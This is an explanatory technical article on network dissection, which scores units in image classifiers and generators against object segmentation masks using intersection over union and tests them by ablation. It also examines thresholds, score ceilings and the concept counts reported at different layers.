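# Finding Units in Image Networks That Match Object Segmentations, and Testing Them by Ablation

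## Units, segmentation masks and ablation

Network dissection is a method for labelling the internal parts of a neural network that works on images. Such a network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are set by training on example pictures. Although no programmer writes a rule for trees or beds, after training some internal channels are active on roughly the pixels that show a tree, a bed or an airplane. Network dissection measures how close that match is by laying each channel's activity over an outline of the object. Companion experiments switch the matched channels off, or force them on, and record how the network's output changes.

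Researchers can read every number inside a trained network and still not know how it works. VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, performs 19.6 billion operations with 138 million learned weights, too many for anyone to follow one by one (Bau, 2021, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that gathers much of this work). A simple way to begin is to divide the network into a few thousand channels and examine each in turn, but single channels may not be meaningful on their own. The idea resembles an old doctrine in neuroscience that single cells represent single elements of perception, and Bau acknowledges that most neuroscientists now favour codes spread over many cells.

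### From picture to activation maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer passes small filters over these grids. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and writes the sum at the corresponding place in a new grid. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, whose filters are three pixels wide and three high. A filter in its first layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, which stay the same everywhere in the image. The network then sets every negative sum to zero, and the resulting grid is called an activation map. If the filter's weights match an edge between dark and light, the map has high numbers along such edges and low numbers or zeros elsewhere.

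The first layer has 64 filters and produces 64 maps. The second layer takes all 64 maps as input, as though they were the colours of a picture, so each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. VGG-16 has thirteen of these layers. Because each layer combines the maps from the previous one, later layers can detect patterns far more complicated than an edge.

A unit here is one channel, meaning one filter together with the map it produces. Bau treats the whole map as a single unit with readings at many positions because all the positions share one set of weights, so a pattern that produces a high number in one part of the picture produces one wherever else it appears. Some writers would instead call each number in a map a neuron, which would give 100,352 neurons in each of the last layers of VGG-16, which each have 512 maps of 196 positions. Bau's example is unit 208 in the last convolutional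 layer of a VGG-16 that classifies places. On a photograph of a baseball field, its map is high over the upper bodies of two players. Across many photographs, it is high on people wearing hats and much lower on people without them.

VGG-16 shrinks its maps between groups of layers. A pooling step divides each map into squares of two by two positions and keeps only the largest number in each square, which halves the width and height. An image of 224 by 224 pixels goes through four such steps before the last group of convolutional layers, so the maps shrink from 224 positions a side to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. Each position in a 14 by 14 map corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. This is too coarse for any unit in those layers to trace the edge of an airplane's wing, even if the unit is reliably active on airplanes.

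### Masks and overlap

A segmentation mask labels every pixel of an image yes or no for whether a given concept is present there. The mask for "tree" is yes on the leaves and trunk and no everywhere else. Each concept has its own mask, and masks may overlap. In the image collection that Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled for *Network Dissection* (2017), for example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black. People can draw masks by hand, and a reference segmenter, a separate network trained to produce masks, can supply any that are missing.

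The usual measure of agreement between a map and a mask is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. Suppose an image of ten by ten pixels contains a tree four pixels wide and five high, so the mask marks 20 pixels as tree. A unit's map, scaled up to the size of the image, is active on a block of four by four pixels that is one column too far to the right and misses the tree's bottom row. Twelve of the block's 16 pixels fall on the tree. The intersection is 12, the union is 20 + 16 − 12 = 24, and the IoU is 12/24, or 0.5.

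Dividing by the union lowers the score of a unit that is active over too large or too small an area. A unit active over the entire image covers all of the tree but scores only 20/100, or 0.2. A unit active on just two pixels of the trunk scores 2/20, or 0.1. Counting the pixels on which map and mask agree would be a poor substitute, because a unit that is never active agrees with the mask on all 80 background pixels even though its IoU is zero.

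Comparing a unit's activation map with a binary segmentation mask requires a threshold above which the unit counts as active, because the map's values are continuous. Researchers usually set the threshold so that only the top 0.5% or 1% of the unit's activations exceed it. They then sum the intersections and unions over the whole dataset and divide the total intersection by the total union.

### Classifiers and generators

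A classifier takes an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". The image exists before the network runs, so if a unit's map is high over the snow, the snow was already in the photograph.

A generator works in the opposite direction. The most relevant experiments here use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator learns to produce pictures like those in a training set by competing with a second network that learns to tell the produced pictures from real ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a generator that turns 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen through 15 convolutional layers. Its maps grow from 4 by 4 positions to 256 by 256. One of its units is active wherever a lampshade will appear. The unit's activity helps produce the lampshade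 rather than detect it, because the picture does not yet exist at that stage of the calculation.

In a generator, the layers after any given layer compute the picture from that layer's maps alone, so if the picture shows a tree, those maps must already contain the information needed to draw it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) make this point in *GAN Dissection* to set aside the question of whether the layer contains information about trees. The remaining question is whether that information is in a few units that one could list or spread thinly over all of them.

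The effects of ablation are also easier to observe in a generator than in a classifier. A generator outputs a picture, so a reference segmenter can count the tree pixels before and after a unit is removed. A classifier outputs only class scores. If the score for "baseball field" drops when the hat unit is removed, one plausible explanation is that the network no longer detects baseball caps, but Bau calls such evidence circumstantial because there is no way to query a classifier about what it detects.

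### Matching an object and mattering to the output

Two questions organise the subject. Does a unit's activity match an object? And does the network's output depend on that unit?

Comparing maps with masks can show whether a unit matches an object, but not whether the network depends on that unit. Similarly, a car's speedometer needle closely follows its speed, but disconnecting the needle doesn't change how fast the car goes, because nothing in the engine is controlled by it. Conversely, the fuel pump's fuse doesn't indicate the car's speed, but pulling it out stops the car.

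A unit may be active on trees in every picture but have little effect on later layers, because the filters of the next layer give its map weights close to zero. A unit that matches no listed concept may still carry information the output needs. Bau and colleagues raise this concern in their 2020 paper when they ask whether a tree unit is "a spurious correlation" or has a causal role. "Causal" here refers only to causes within the network's own computation, where overwriting one number changes others, and not to causes in the outside world.

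To test whether a network's output depends on a unit, the experimenter changes the unit's map and compares the new output with the old. The output can be written as f(u, v), where u is the map of the unit under test, v represents the maps of all the other units in the same layer, and f is the rest of the network. Ablation replaces u with a fixed value, usually zero, and computes f(0, v). Insertion replaces u with a high constant k, often only at chosen positions, and computes f(k, v). Both procedures leave the trained weights unchanged and can be applied to one unit or a set of units.

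Ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so it tests whether the network, as it stands, uses the deleted units. Engineers who compress networks also delete units, but they retrain what is left, and the network recovers much of its accuracy. That shows that a network can learn to work without those units. Ablation also differs from painting over the tree in the photograph, which changes the input to every unit at once, so a change in the output doesn't show which units mattered.

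The experiment has a fictional precedent in a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes a patient's "mother neurons". Afterwards the patient can no longer describe his mother, though he still talks about the red dress she wore. Bau retells the story because it shows what a convincing result would look like, with one thing removed and its surroundings left intact. If the patient had lost his abilities more generally, that would show only that the surgeon had done damage.

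### From human inspection to automatic scoring

This line of work started with an observation in networks that classify scenes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with the same architecture, which was older and shallower than VGG-16. One had learned from 1.3 million images to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, and the other had learned from 2.4 million images to distinguish 205 kinds of scene, without any object labels. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2015, and later papers usually cite it under that year.

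The researchers took images that the scene network classified correctly and repeatedly removed the region whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the image. The regions left just before that point were roughly the minimum the network needed. They included the bed in 87% of bedroom images and paintings in 81% of art gallery images. The network's classifications therefore depended on objects in the images, but this test did not show whether they depended on particular units.

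Zhou and colleagues next worked out which part of an image each unit responded to. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, slid an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels across each one, in about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded where the patch changed the unit's activation. The regions that mattered were much smaller than the architecture allowed. In the scene network's last pooling layer, a unit could depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged 72. They could then use these measurements to cut out the region of any image that had activated a unit.

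Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 cut-outs that activated each unit most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the cut-outs that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that plainly did not belong, which workers had to reject before submitting. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their cut-outs.

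In the last pooling layer of the scene network, which has 256 units, many of those themes were objects. Fifteen units were active on buildings, nine on people and six on lamps, each of the six on a different type of lamp. The object network had fifteen dog units, which is less surprising, since dogs are among the classes it was trained to recognise. Zhou and colleagues tested two other explanations for the scene network's object units. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the best single clue. Training seems to favour objects that help with the task over objects that are merely common. The same layer also had 115 units that did not detect objects, and the researchers did not rule out that textures or parts of objects also contributed to scene recognition.

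Human inspection is slow, because somebody must study 60 pictures for every unit in every layer of every network. Free descriptions are also hard to compare between networks, since one person may write "horizontal lines" where another writes "crosswalk". In 2017 Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with segmentation masks, so that a computer could score each unit against more than a thousand concepts and give it the best-matching label. This made it easy to find which concept a unit matches. In 2018 the focus shifted to whether networks depend on individual units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reported how removing a single unit affects a classifier's accuracy on each class, and Bau and colleagues switched units off and on inside GANs. In 2020 Bau and colleagues combined the scoring and the interventions in one study of a classifier and a generator.

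## How a unit's segmentation score is computed

Network dissection treats each unit as a crude segmenter and scores it by IoU. The score depends on the unit, on how many pixels pass the threshold, and on how much of the dataset the concept covers. Each of the last two effects is large enough to change whether a unit counts as a detector.

### The Broden dataset

The 2017 procedure needs pictures with masks for everything from colours to whole scenes. No single collection had them all, so Bau and colleagues merged five into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset.

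| Category | Average images per class | Classes | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Generated by a program |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

Most of the masks follow outlines pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. The mask for "bedroom" therefore covers every pixel of a bedroom photograph, including any that show a window or a cat. For the colour labels, a program gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

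The five collections used different vocabularies, so the researchers merged synonyms to make each class correspond to an English word. They ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". They also blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped every label with fewer than ten images.

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, but the same paper gives the number of segmentation tasks for each unit as 1,197. An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), prints the same table and gives its total as 1,197 classes. The difference of 179 may come from words that fall under two categories after the merger. For example, a door could be an object in one picture and part of a car in another. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released assigns each word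 a single primary category, the one in which it has the most coverage. The table may therefore count such a word in both rows while the scoring program counts it once. This is an inference from the code, but if it is right, both totals are correct and 1,197 is the number of candidate labels for a unit.

### From activation maps to a label

The computer first runs the network on every Broden image and stores each unit's activation map. This requires only forward passes, with no training. According to the code's instructions, it takes about 40 minutes for one layer of AlexNet, a small older classifier.

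The next step is to set an activation threshold T for each unit, chosen so that only 0.5% of the unit's values across all positions in all images exceed it. Each unit gets its own T because activations range differently from unit to unit, so a value of 20 may be routine for one and extreme for another.

On a 14 by 14 map, 0.5% of the 196 positions is about one position per image on average, but the active positions can be concentrated in a few images. Suppose a unit is active at 20 positions whenever an airplane appears. If one image in twenty shows an airplane, those images account for all of the unit's active positions. If only one in a hundred does, they account for about a fifth, and the rest fall wherever the unit has its next-highest values. A fixed percentage therefore produces some false alarms for any unit that is selective for something rare.

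The maps are much smaller than the masks, so the program scales them up by bilinear interpolation. Each pixel gets an average of the four nearest readings on the small grid, weighted toward the closer ones. A pixel halfway between readings of 10 and 2 gets 6. The program places each reading at the centre of its receptive field, the square region of the input image that the reading depends on.

It then marks every pixel at or above T as active and the rest as inactive. The share of active pixels in the enlarged maps is approximately rather than exactly 0.5%, because T comes from the small maps and interpolation flattens their peaks.

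The unit now has a yes-or-no mask M(x) for each image x, and Broden supplies a mask L(x) for each concept. The score of the unit for that concept is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where the vertical bars count pixels and both sums run over images. The program computes this for every pairing of a unit with a concept. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and a unit whose best IoU exceeds 0.04 counts as a detector. A unit may pass 0.04 for several concepts, but the published tallies use only the first.

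For the concept "table", the sums include only images that have at least one object label, and for a texture, only images with a texture label. This is necessary because Broden's sources don't all label the same kinds of concept. A photograph from the texture collection may show a chequered cloth on a table, but nobody outlined the table. If the sums included that photograph, a unit that correctly responded to the table would get a lower score.

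This rule removes only some of the missing labels. It works by category, so a photograph with one labelled object stays in the sum for all 584 objects, including any that its source never labelled. Pixels in such a photograph that have no object label also count as pixels where the object is absent. The released code has an option to ignore these pixels, but it is switched off, with the comment that it "does not work that well".

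### Why the pixel counts are pooled

The formula adds up pixels across the dataset before dividing. Computing an IoU for each image and averaging the results can give a score that differs by a factor of two, even on ordinary numbers.

| Image | Active pixels | Concept pixels | Both | Either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 0.43 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
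| Pooled | 25 | 40 | 15 | 50 | 0.30 |

The pooled IoU is 15/50, or 0.30. The mean of the three separate scores is 0.14, because B's five stray pixels lower the mean as much as a complete failure on a large object would. A single stray pixel in B would have lowered it by the same amount.

Averaging also has no good way to handle images that contain neither the concept nor any activity, because their IoU is 0/0. Most images in a large dataset are like this for most concepts. Counting them as 1 would push nearly every average towards 1, and counting them as 0 would push nearly every average towards 0. These images add nothing to either of the pooled sums.

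Pooling also lets large objects dominate the score. A close-up airplane that fills 10,000 pixels counts as much as a hundred distant airplanes of 100 pixels each, so a unit can score well even if it matches only the close-ups.

### The highest score a threshold allows

Fixing the share of active pixels puts a limit on the IoU. Let a unit be active on a fraction q of all pixels, and let the concept cover a fraction f. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

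IoU ≤ min(q, f) / max(q, f)

and a unit reaches this ceiling only if one region lies entirely inside the other. With q = 0.005 and a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels, the ceiling is 0.005/0.10 = 0.05. A unit whose active pixels all fall on that concept, without one error, would barely pass the cut-off of 0.04.

The score also has a ceiling when the concept is small. If f is 0.0001, the ceiling is 0.0001/0.005 = 0.02, because most of the unit's active pixels must lie outside the concept however well the unit is tuned. At q = 0.005, the ceiling falls below 0.04 for concepts that cover more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels, so no unit can be a detector of them.

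*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) includes a simulated case that shows how severe this can be. An artificial unit is active on 5% of samples, and a concept is present in 0.1% of them. The unit is active on 90% of the samples with the concept. The listed probabilities give an IoU of only 0.018, close to the maximum of 0.02 possible at these frequencies.

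Broden's colours come near the upper limit. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels and has a maximum score of 0.055. Common colours have lower maximums. Size may also explain part of the differences in score between objects. MIT's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the scores of individual units in one layer. The tree units score between 0.04 and 0.06, the best car unit scores 0.19, and the best mountain unit scores 0.14. Trees usually take up more of a photograph than cars, so a tree unit could be nearly as precise as the car unit and still score far lower.

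### The score expected by chance

If a unit's activity has nothing to do with the concept, the fraction of pixels where both hold is the product qf. The fraction where either holds is q + f − qf, so the expected IoU is

qf / (q + f − qf)

For q = 0.005 and f = 0.10, this gives 0.0005/0.1045, or 0.0048. For a concept as rare as the unit's activity, with f also 0.005, it gives 0.0025. The value cannot exceed q, because even a concept that covered every pixel would give an IoU of q. At q = 0.005, a score of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times what an unrelated unit would get, although it would be very low for segmentation software.

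However, complete independence is an easy standard to beat. Grass tends to be at the bottom of photographs, so a unit that is more active at the bottom of every picture will overlap with grass more than it would by chance. The program also reports the best of 1,197 scores, which will be higher than a typical score.

The category rule changes both calculations. T comes from all the images, but the IoU for a texture uses only the images with texture labels, and the unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels there. Let s be the share of the dataset's pixels that lie in the images for a category, and let a be the share of the unit's active pixels that lie in those images. The fraction that matters is then

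q′ = q × a / s

with f measured on the same images. Suppose half the dataset has object labels. If all of a unit's activity falls in that half, q′ is 0.01, and its ceiling for an object covering a tenth of those pixels rises from 0.05 to 0.10. If only a tenth of its activity falls there, q′ is 0.001 and the ceiling drops to 0.01.

This effect can be large for textures. The average colour appears in 59,250 images, so Broden contains at least that many. The 47 textures average 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 images, or 11% of the dataset, have a texture label. A unit that is active only on those images is active on at least 4.5% of their pixels, nine times the nominal 0.5%. If each of those images has one texture label, an average texture covers 1/47 of their pixels, and the chance score rises from 0.004 to about 0.015. A unit that responded to close-ups of surfaces in general, with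 no preference for any of the 47 textures, would therefore reach more than a third of the cut-off score.

### What passing 0.04 means

The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors in each network but not the networks' ranking. This makes the cut-off adequate for ranking networks, which was their purpose, but doesn't make it a meaningful boundary for any single unit.

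The share of a unit's active pixels that must lie on a concept for the unit to pass depends on how much of the images the concept covers. At an IoU of t, the overlap must equal t(q + f)/(1 + t) of all pixels. For a unit active on 0.5% of pixels (q = 0.005) and a concept covering 10% (f = 0.10), an IoU of 0.04 requires 81% of the unit's active pixels to lie on the concept. For a concept covering 0.5% (f = 0.005), it requires only 7.7%. Calling this second unit a detector overstates how well it matches the concept, since more than nine-tenths of its active pixels would lie elsewhere. The score still reflects a real association, because the overlap is about fifteen times what chance would give.

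The number of units that pass the cut-off is also a poor measure of training progress. MIT's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* appears to describe the same kind of layer at an earlier stage of training, since several unit numbers have the same labels in both lists. Nearly as many units pass at that earlier stage, but they cover far fewer labels, and ten or more of them are labelled grass.

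A score that is high for a unit would be low for a segmentation program. The project page of Bau and colleagues shows 30 units from three scene classifiers, selected to illustrate objects such as dogs, trains and airplanes, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. Since these are chosen examples, most detector units in those networks presumably score lower.

The number of images adds uncertainty. Yan and colleagues derive a bound on how far a measured IoU can lie from the value that an unlimited supply of similar images would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

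√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of samples in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. At 95% confidence the bound is 0.14 for n = 100 and 0.043 for n = 1,000. To guarantee an error below 0.04 for all 1,197 concepts at once, n would have to be about 3,400 for each of them. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors near an IoU of zero are much smaller.

It also assumes independent samples. Broden scores are based on pixel counts, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so a million pixels from 38 photographs, the average number for a scene class in Broden, are not a million independent samples. Labels with only ten images also qualify. A different set of photographs could easily reverse a narrow win by a rare label.

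### Masks from a reference segmenter

By 2020 Bau and colleagues had replaced Broden's masks with masks made by a segmentation network called Unified Perceptual Parsing. They scored units in a VGG-16 scene classifier on 36,500 photographs of the same type as its training data, but which it had not seen in training. They also raised the share of pixels counted as active from 0.5% to 1% but kept the cut-off at 0.04.

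A reference segmenter can check every photograph for every concept, so the 2020 formula omits the category rule, which was introduced because some labels were missing. Researchers can also choose photographs that suit the network instead of relying on those people have already labelled. The 2020 list of concepts includes objects, parts, materials and colours but no longer includes scenes or textures, so a unit that responds to a chequered pattern gets another label or none.

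The paper reports 1,825 concepts, although the classes it lists (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours) add up to 1,823. Most of the parts are artificial. To find units that respond to one side of an object, the researchers split each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves, which would account for 1,340 of the parts (four for each of the 335 objects).

The segmenter's own errors now affect the score. Averaged over classes, its masks have an IoU with human masks of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If the masks for an object had an IoU of 0.234 with its true outlines, a unit that matched those outlines at every pixel would also score 0.234. These averages weight rare and common classes equally, so the masks may be much better for beds or buildings and worse for things rarely seen in training.

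The segmenter's errors can raise a unit's score as well as lower it. If the segmenter wrongly marked jet bridges as airplanes, a unit that was active on jet bridges would get a higher score for airplanes. An IoU computed from the segmenter's output measures agreement between two networks, which may share tendencies that people do not have.

One way to guard against this is to test a unit on labels that the segmenter did not produce. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer had an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". The researchers tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with class labels, by predicting an airplane whenever the unit's highest value in a photograph passed a fixed level. This rule was 85.6% accurate at telling the two airplane classes from the rest, with both sides weighted equally so that chance was 50%. The result supports the label but doesn't show how well the unit matches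 an airplane's outline, because ImageNet's labels apply to whole images.

### Thresholds fitted to each concept

Generated images have no human-made masks, so the study of generators needed a segmentation model from the start to provide reference masks. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues also replaced the fixed percentage with a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept.

The program picks the threshold t that maximizes I/H, the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy. Both quantities come from information theory and are computed from two yes-or-no values at each pixel, which record whether the unit is active there at threshold t and whether the concept is present. The joint entropy H is the average amount of information needed to record both values, and the mutual information I is how much one value reveals about the other. The ratio is 0 when the values are unrelated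 and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose, as above, that a concept covers a tenth of all pixels and a unit's highest values all fall inside it. If only the top 0.5% count as active, the IoU is 0.05 and I/H is about 0.03. Lowering the threshold until the active region exactly fills the concept raises both to 1. Fitting the threshold therefore adjusts q to suit f, so the ceiling of min(q, f)/max(q, f) no longer limits the score.

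This flexibility could inflate scores if the program fitted t on the same images it used for scoring, so the researchers set the thresholds on a separate validation set. I/H also doesn't distinguish positive from negative associations, so a unit that is consistently inactive on tables could get a high I/H for "table". Its IoU would be low, which keeps it from getting the label.

Scores under this scheme can be much higher than in the 2017 results. One unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one unit in a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29, each measured on 1,000 generated images. To count as matching a class, a unit needed an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. The accuracy condition is weak because a unit that is never active meets it for any class that covers less than a quarter of the pixels.

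Reference segmenters are trained on real photographs, so they are also less reliable on the unrealistic pictures a poor generator produces. When the researchers dissected an older bedroom generator, some of its units received labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building" because the pictures were too distorted for the segmenter to label reliably.

They fixed this by leaving out units associated with unrealistic images. For each unit they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 with the highest activations, and compared these with 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. Ignoring units with a distance of 55 or more removed the implausible labels. The right limit depends on the type of image, so it has to be set again for each generator.

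### Networks without convolutional maps

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, through its layers. It has no activation maps of the kind described so far, but an experimenter can build one from the tokens. An image 224 pixels wide and high, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 rows of 14 tokens, the same grid as the last layers of VGG-16. To score one entry in the list, the experimenter can read that entry from all 196 tokens and arrange the values by patch position into a 14 by 14 map. The rest of the procedure can then continue as before. Many vision transformers also have a token for the whole image, which has no position and must be left out of the map.

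A transformer unit's values also form a grid, but each value is less closely tied to its position in the image. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions, while a transformer layer can mix information from patches anywhere in the image, so a high value at one patch may depend on something far away. Values can also be negative, and a threshold that selects the top 0.5% ignores anything large negative values might indicate. A low IoU is therefore weaker evidence against a match in a transformer than in a convolutional network.

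### Which scores can be compared

| Version | Images | Masks | Active pixels | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, classifiers | Broden | Mostly drawn by people | Top 0.5% | IoU above 0.04 |
| 2018, generators | Generated | Reference segmenter | Fitted to each concept | IoU above 0.05, pixel accuracy above 0.75 |
| 2020, classifiers and generators | Held-out or generated | Reference segmenter | Top 1% | IoU of at least 0.04 |

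IoU scores are safest to compare when two units are scored for the same concept with the same images, masks and threshold rule. Bau and colleagues describe IoU as "comparable across networks", which is mostly right under those conditions. The ceiling is then nearly the same for both units, apart from differences in q′ introduced by the category rule. Map resolution remains a problem, because a layer with a finer grid can match the shape of a thin lamp-post more closely than a coarser one, even if both respond to lamp-posts equally reliably.

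Raw scores for different concepts are not directly comparable, because the maximum possible IoU depends on how many pixels the concept covers. An IoU of 0.045 for something that covers a tenth of the pixels is 90% of the maximum, whereas 0.19 for a small object might be well below it. Dividing the IoU by its maximum gives a rough correction. For each unit's best score in every category, the 2017 code records the number of active pixels, concept pixels and shared pixels. These counts are enough to calculate the maximum and the share of active pixels that lie on the concept, both of which help to interpret the IoU. Calculating the chance level also requires the total number of pixels in the images scored.

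Scores from different versions are not comparable, even for the same concept. Moving from the top 0.5% to the top 1% doubles the highest possible score for a concept that covers a tenth of the pixels and halves it for one that covers 0.2%, so a cut-off of 0.04 became easier to pass for large concepts and harder for small ones. The table unit scored 0.34 in the generator and the airplane unit scored 0.09 in the classifier, but the threshold rules, images and concepts were different, so the gap is not evidence that generators have better-matched units. Results for generators from 2018 and 2020 are not comparable either, because the later study applied the fixed 1% rule to both kinds of network.

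## Which concepts the score finds, and whether single units are special

Bau and colleagues (2020) scored every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In the last of these layers, the 512 units match 93 distinct concepts with an IoU of at least 0.04: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units share labels such as "airplane" and "head". The training labels name only whole scenes, so the network never received an outline of any object.

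### An airplane unit without airplane labels

Unit 150 in that layer matches airplanes, although "airplane" is not one of the training labels. Its most active pixels overlap with airplanes at an IoU of 9.0%. Five of the 365 scene classes concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs in these classes don't always show an airplane.

That figure is less modest when compared with the highest score possible. The five classes make up 1.4% of the test photographs. If airplanes filled a fifth of each of those photographs and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.27% of all pixels. The unit must be active on 1% of pixels, so under these assumptions even a perfect airplane unit could not score above 0.27.

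The unit's 85.6% accuracy on ImageNet gives equal weight to airplanes and to everything else, so it does not reflect how rare airplanes are. The unit carries information about airplanes, but it would be poor at finding them on its own. A random thousand ImageNet photographs would contain about two airplanes, and if the unit is right 85.6% of the time on both airplanes and other images, it would produce about 144 false alarms.

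### How the concepts change with depth

Early layers of a classifier mostly match colours and textures, and later ones mostly match objects. The most detailed breakdown is in Zhou and colleagues' extended 2017 study, which covers the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The categories in this breakdown come from descriptions that some people wrote and others confirmed, so they don't depend on an IoU cut-off.

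| Layer | Units | Units with a confirmed description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours fall from 63% of the described units in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. First-layer filters cover patches too small to contain an object such as a car. Scoring by IoU gives the same general order. In VGG-16, parts peak slightly before objects. The units two layers before the end match 25 parts and 28 object classes, while those in the last layer match 22 parts and 51 object classes.

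In a generator, the middle layers have the most matches. The kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues dissected is a Progressive GAN, which is trained on tiny images first and then on progressively larger ones. The fifth of its 15 layers matches the most object and part classes. Of that layer's 512 units, 19 match objects, 41 match parts, one matches a material and six match colours. Many of the parts are halves of objects, such as the top of an oven.

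The low counts in the first few layers may be partly due to the measurement. A map in these layers has only 4 by 4 positions, each covering 64 by 64 pixels of the finished picture, so it could not match the outline of a small lampshade even if the unit controlled the lampshade. The last layers have maps as fine as the picture, so this doesn't apply to them. They probably match fewer objects because they deal more with colours and edges.

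The 51 object classes in the classifier and the 19 object units in the generator don't show which network is better organised, because one figure counts classes and the other counts units, and the generator was trained only on kitchen images.

When one unit in a generator matches a concept, other units may also produce that concept. Unit 314 in the kitchen network matches parts of windows, and a threshold on its peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. But the generator often produces large windows when unit 314's peak activation is below the threshold.

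### What changed the counts in 2017

The 2017 comparisons used Broden to count the distinct concepts matched by units in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this ranking as a benefit of depth, but the architectures also differ in other ways, including the number of units in that layer. VGG had the most concepts per unit.

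Bau and colleagues tested width separately by tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplifying the layers after it. The new network's units matched many more concepts, and its accuracy was nearly the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. Either AlexNet could not separate more concepts, or separating more would not have helped it recognise scenes.

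Networks with the same architecture matched more concepts when trained on Places, a collection of scenes, than when trained on ImageNet, where each photograph centres on one object. A scene usually contains several objects, so detecting each of them may help classify it.

Self-supervised networks, which learn from the pictures or videos themselves instead of human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Their detectors often matched the training task. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. One that learned to predict the sounds accompanying a video had some detectors for people and cars. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions. It had many object detectors, so human supervision other than class labels can produce them too.

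Three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights matched similar numbers of concepts. In one training run, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps. The layer as a whole did not go through a texture stage first, but single units could change concept. Two units responded to roads before they became detectors for cars and airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. For example, a unit that detected white dogs became one that detected waterfalls.

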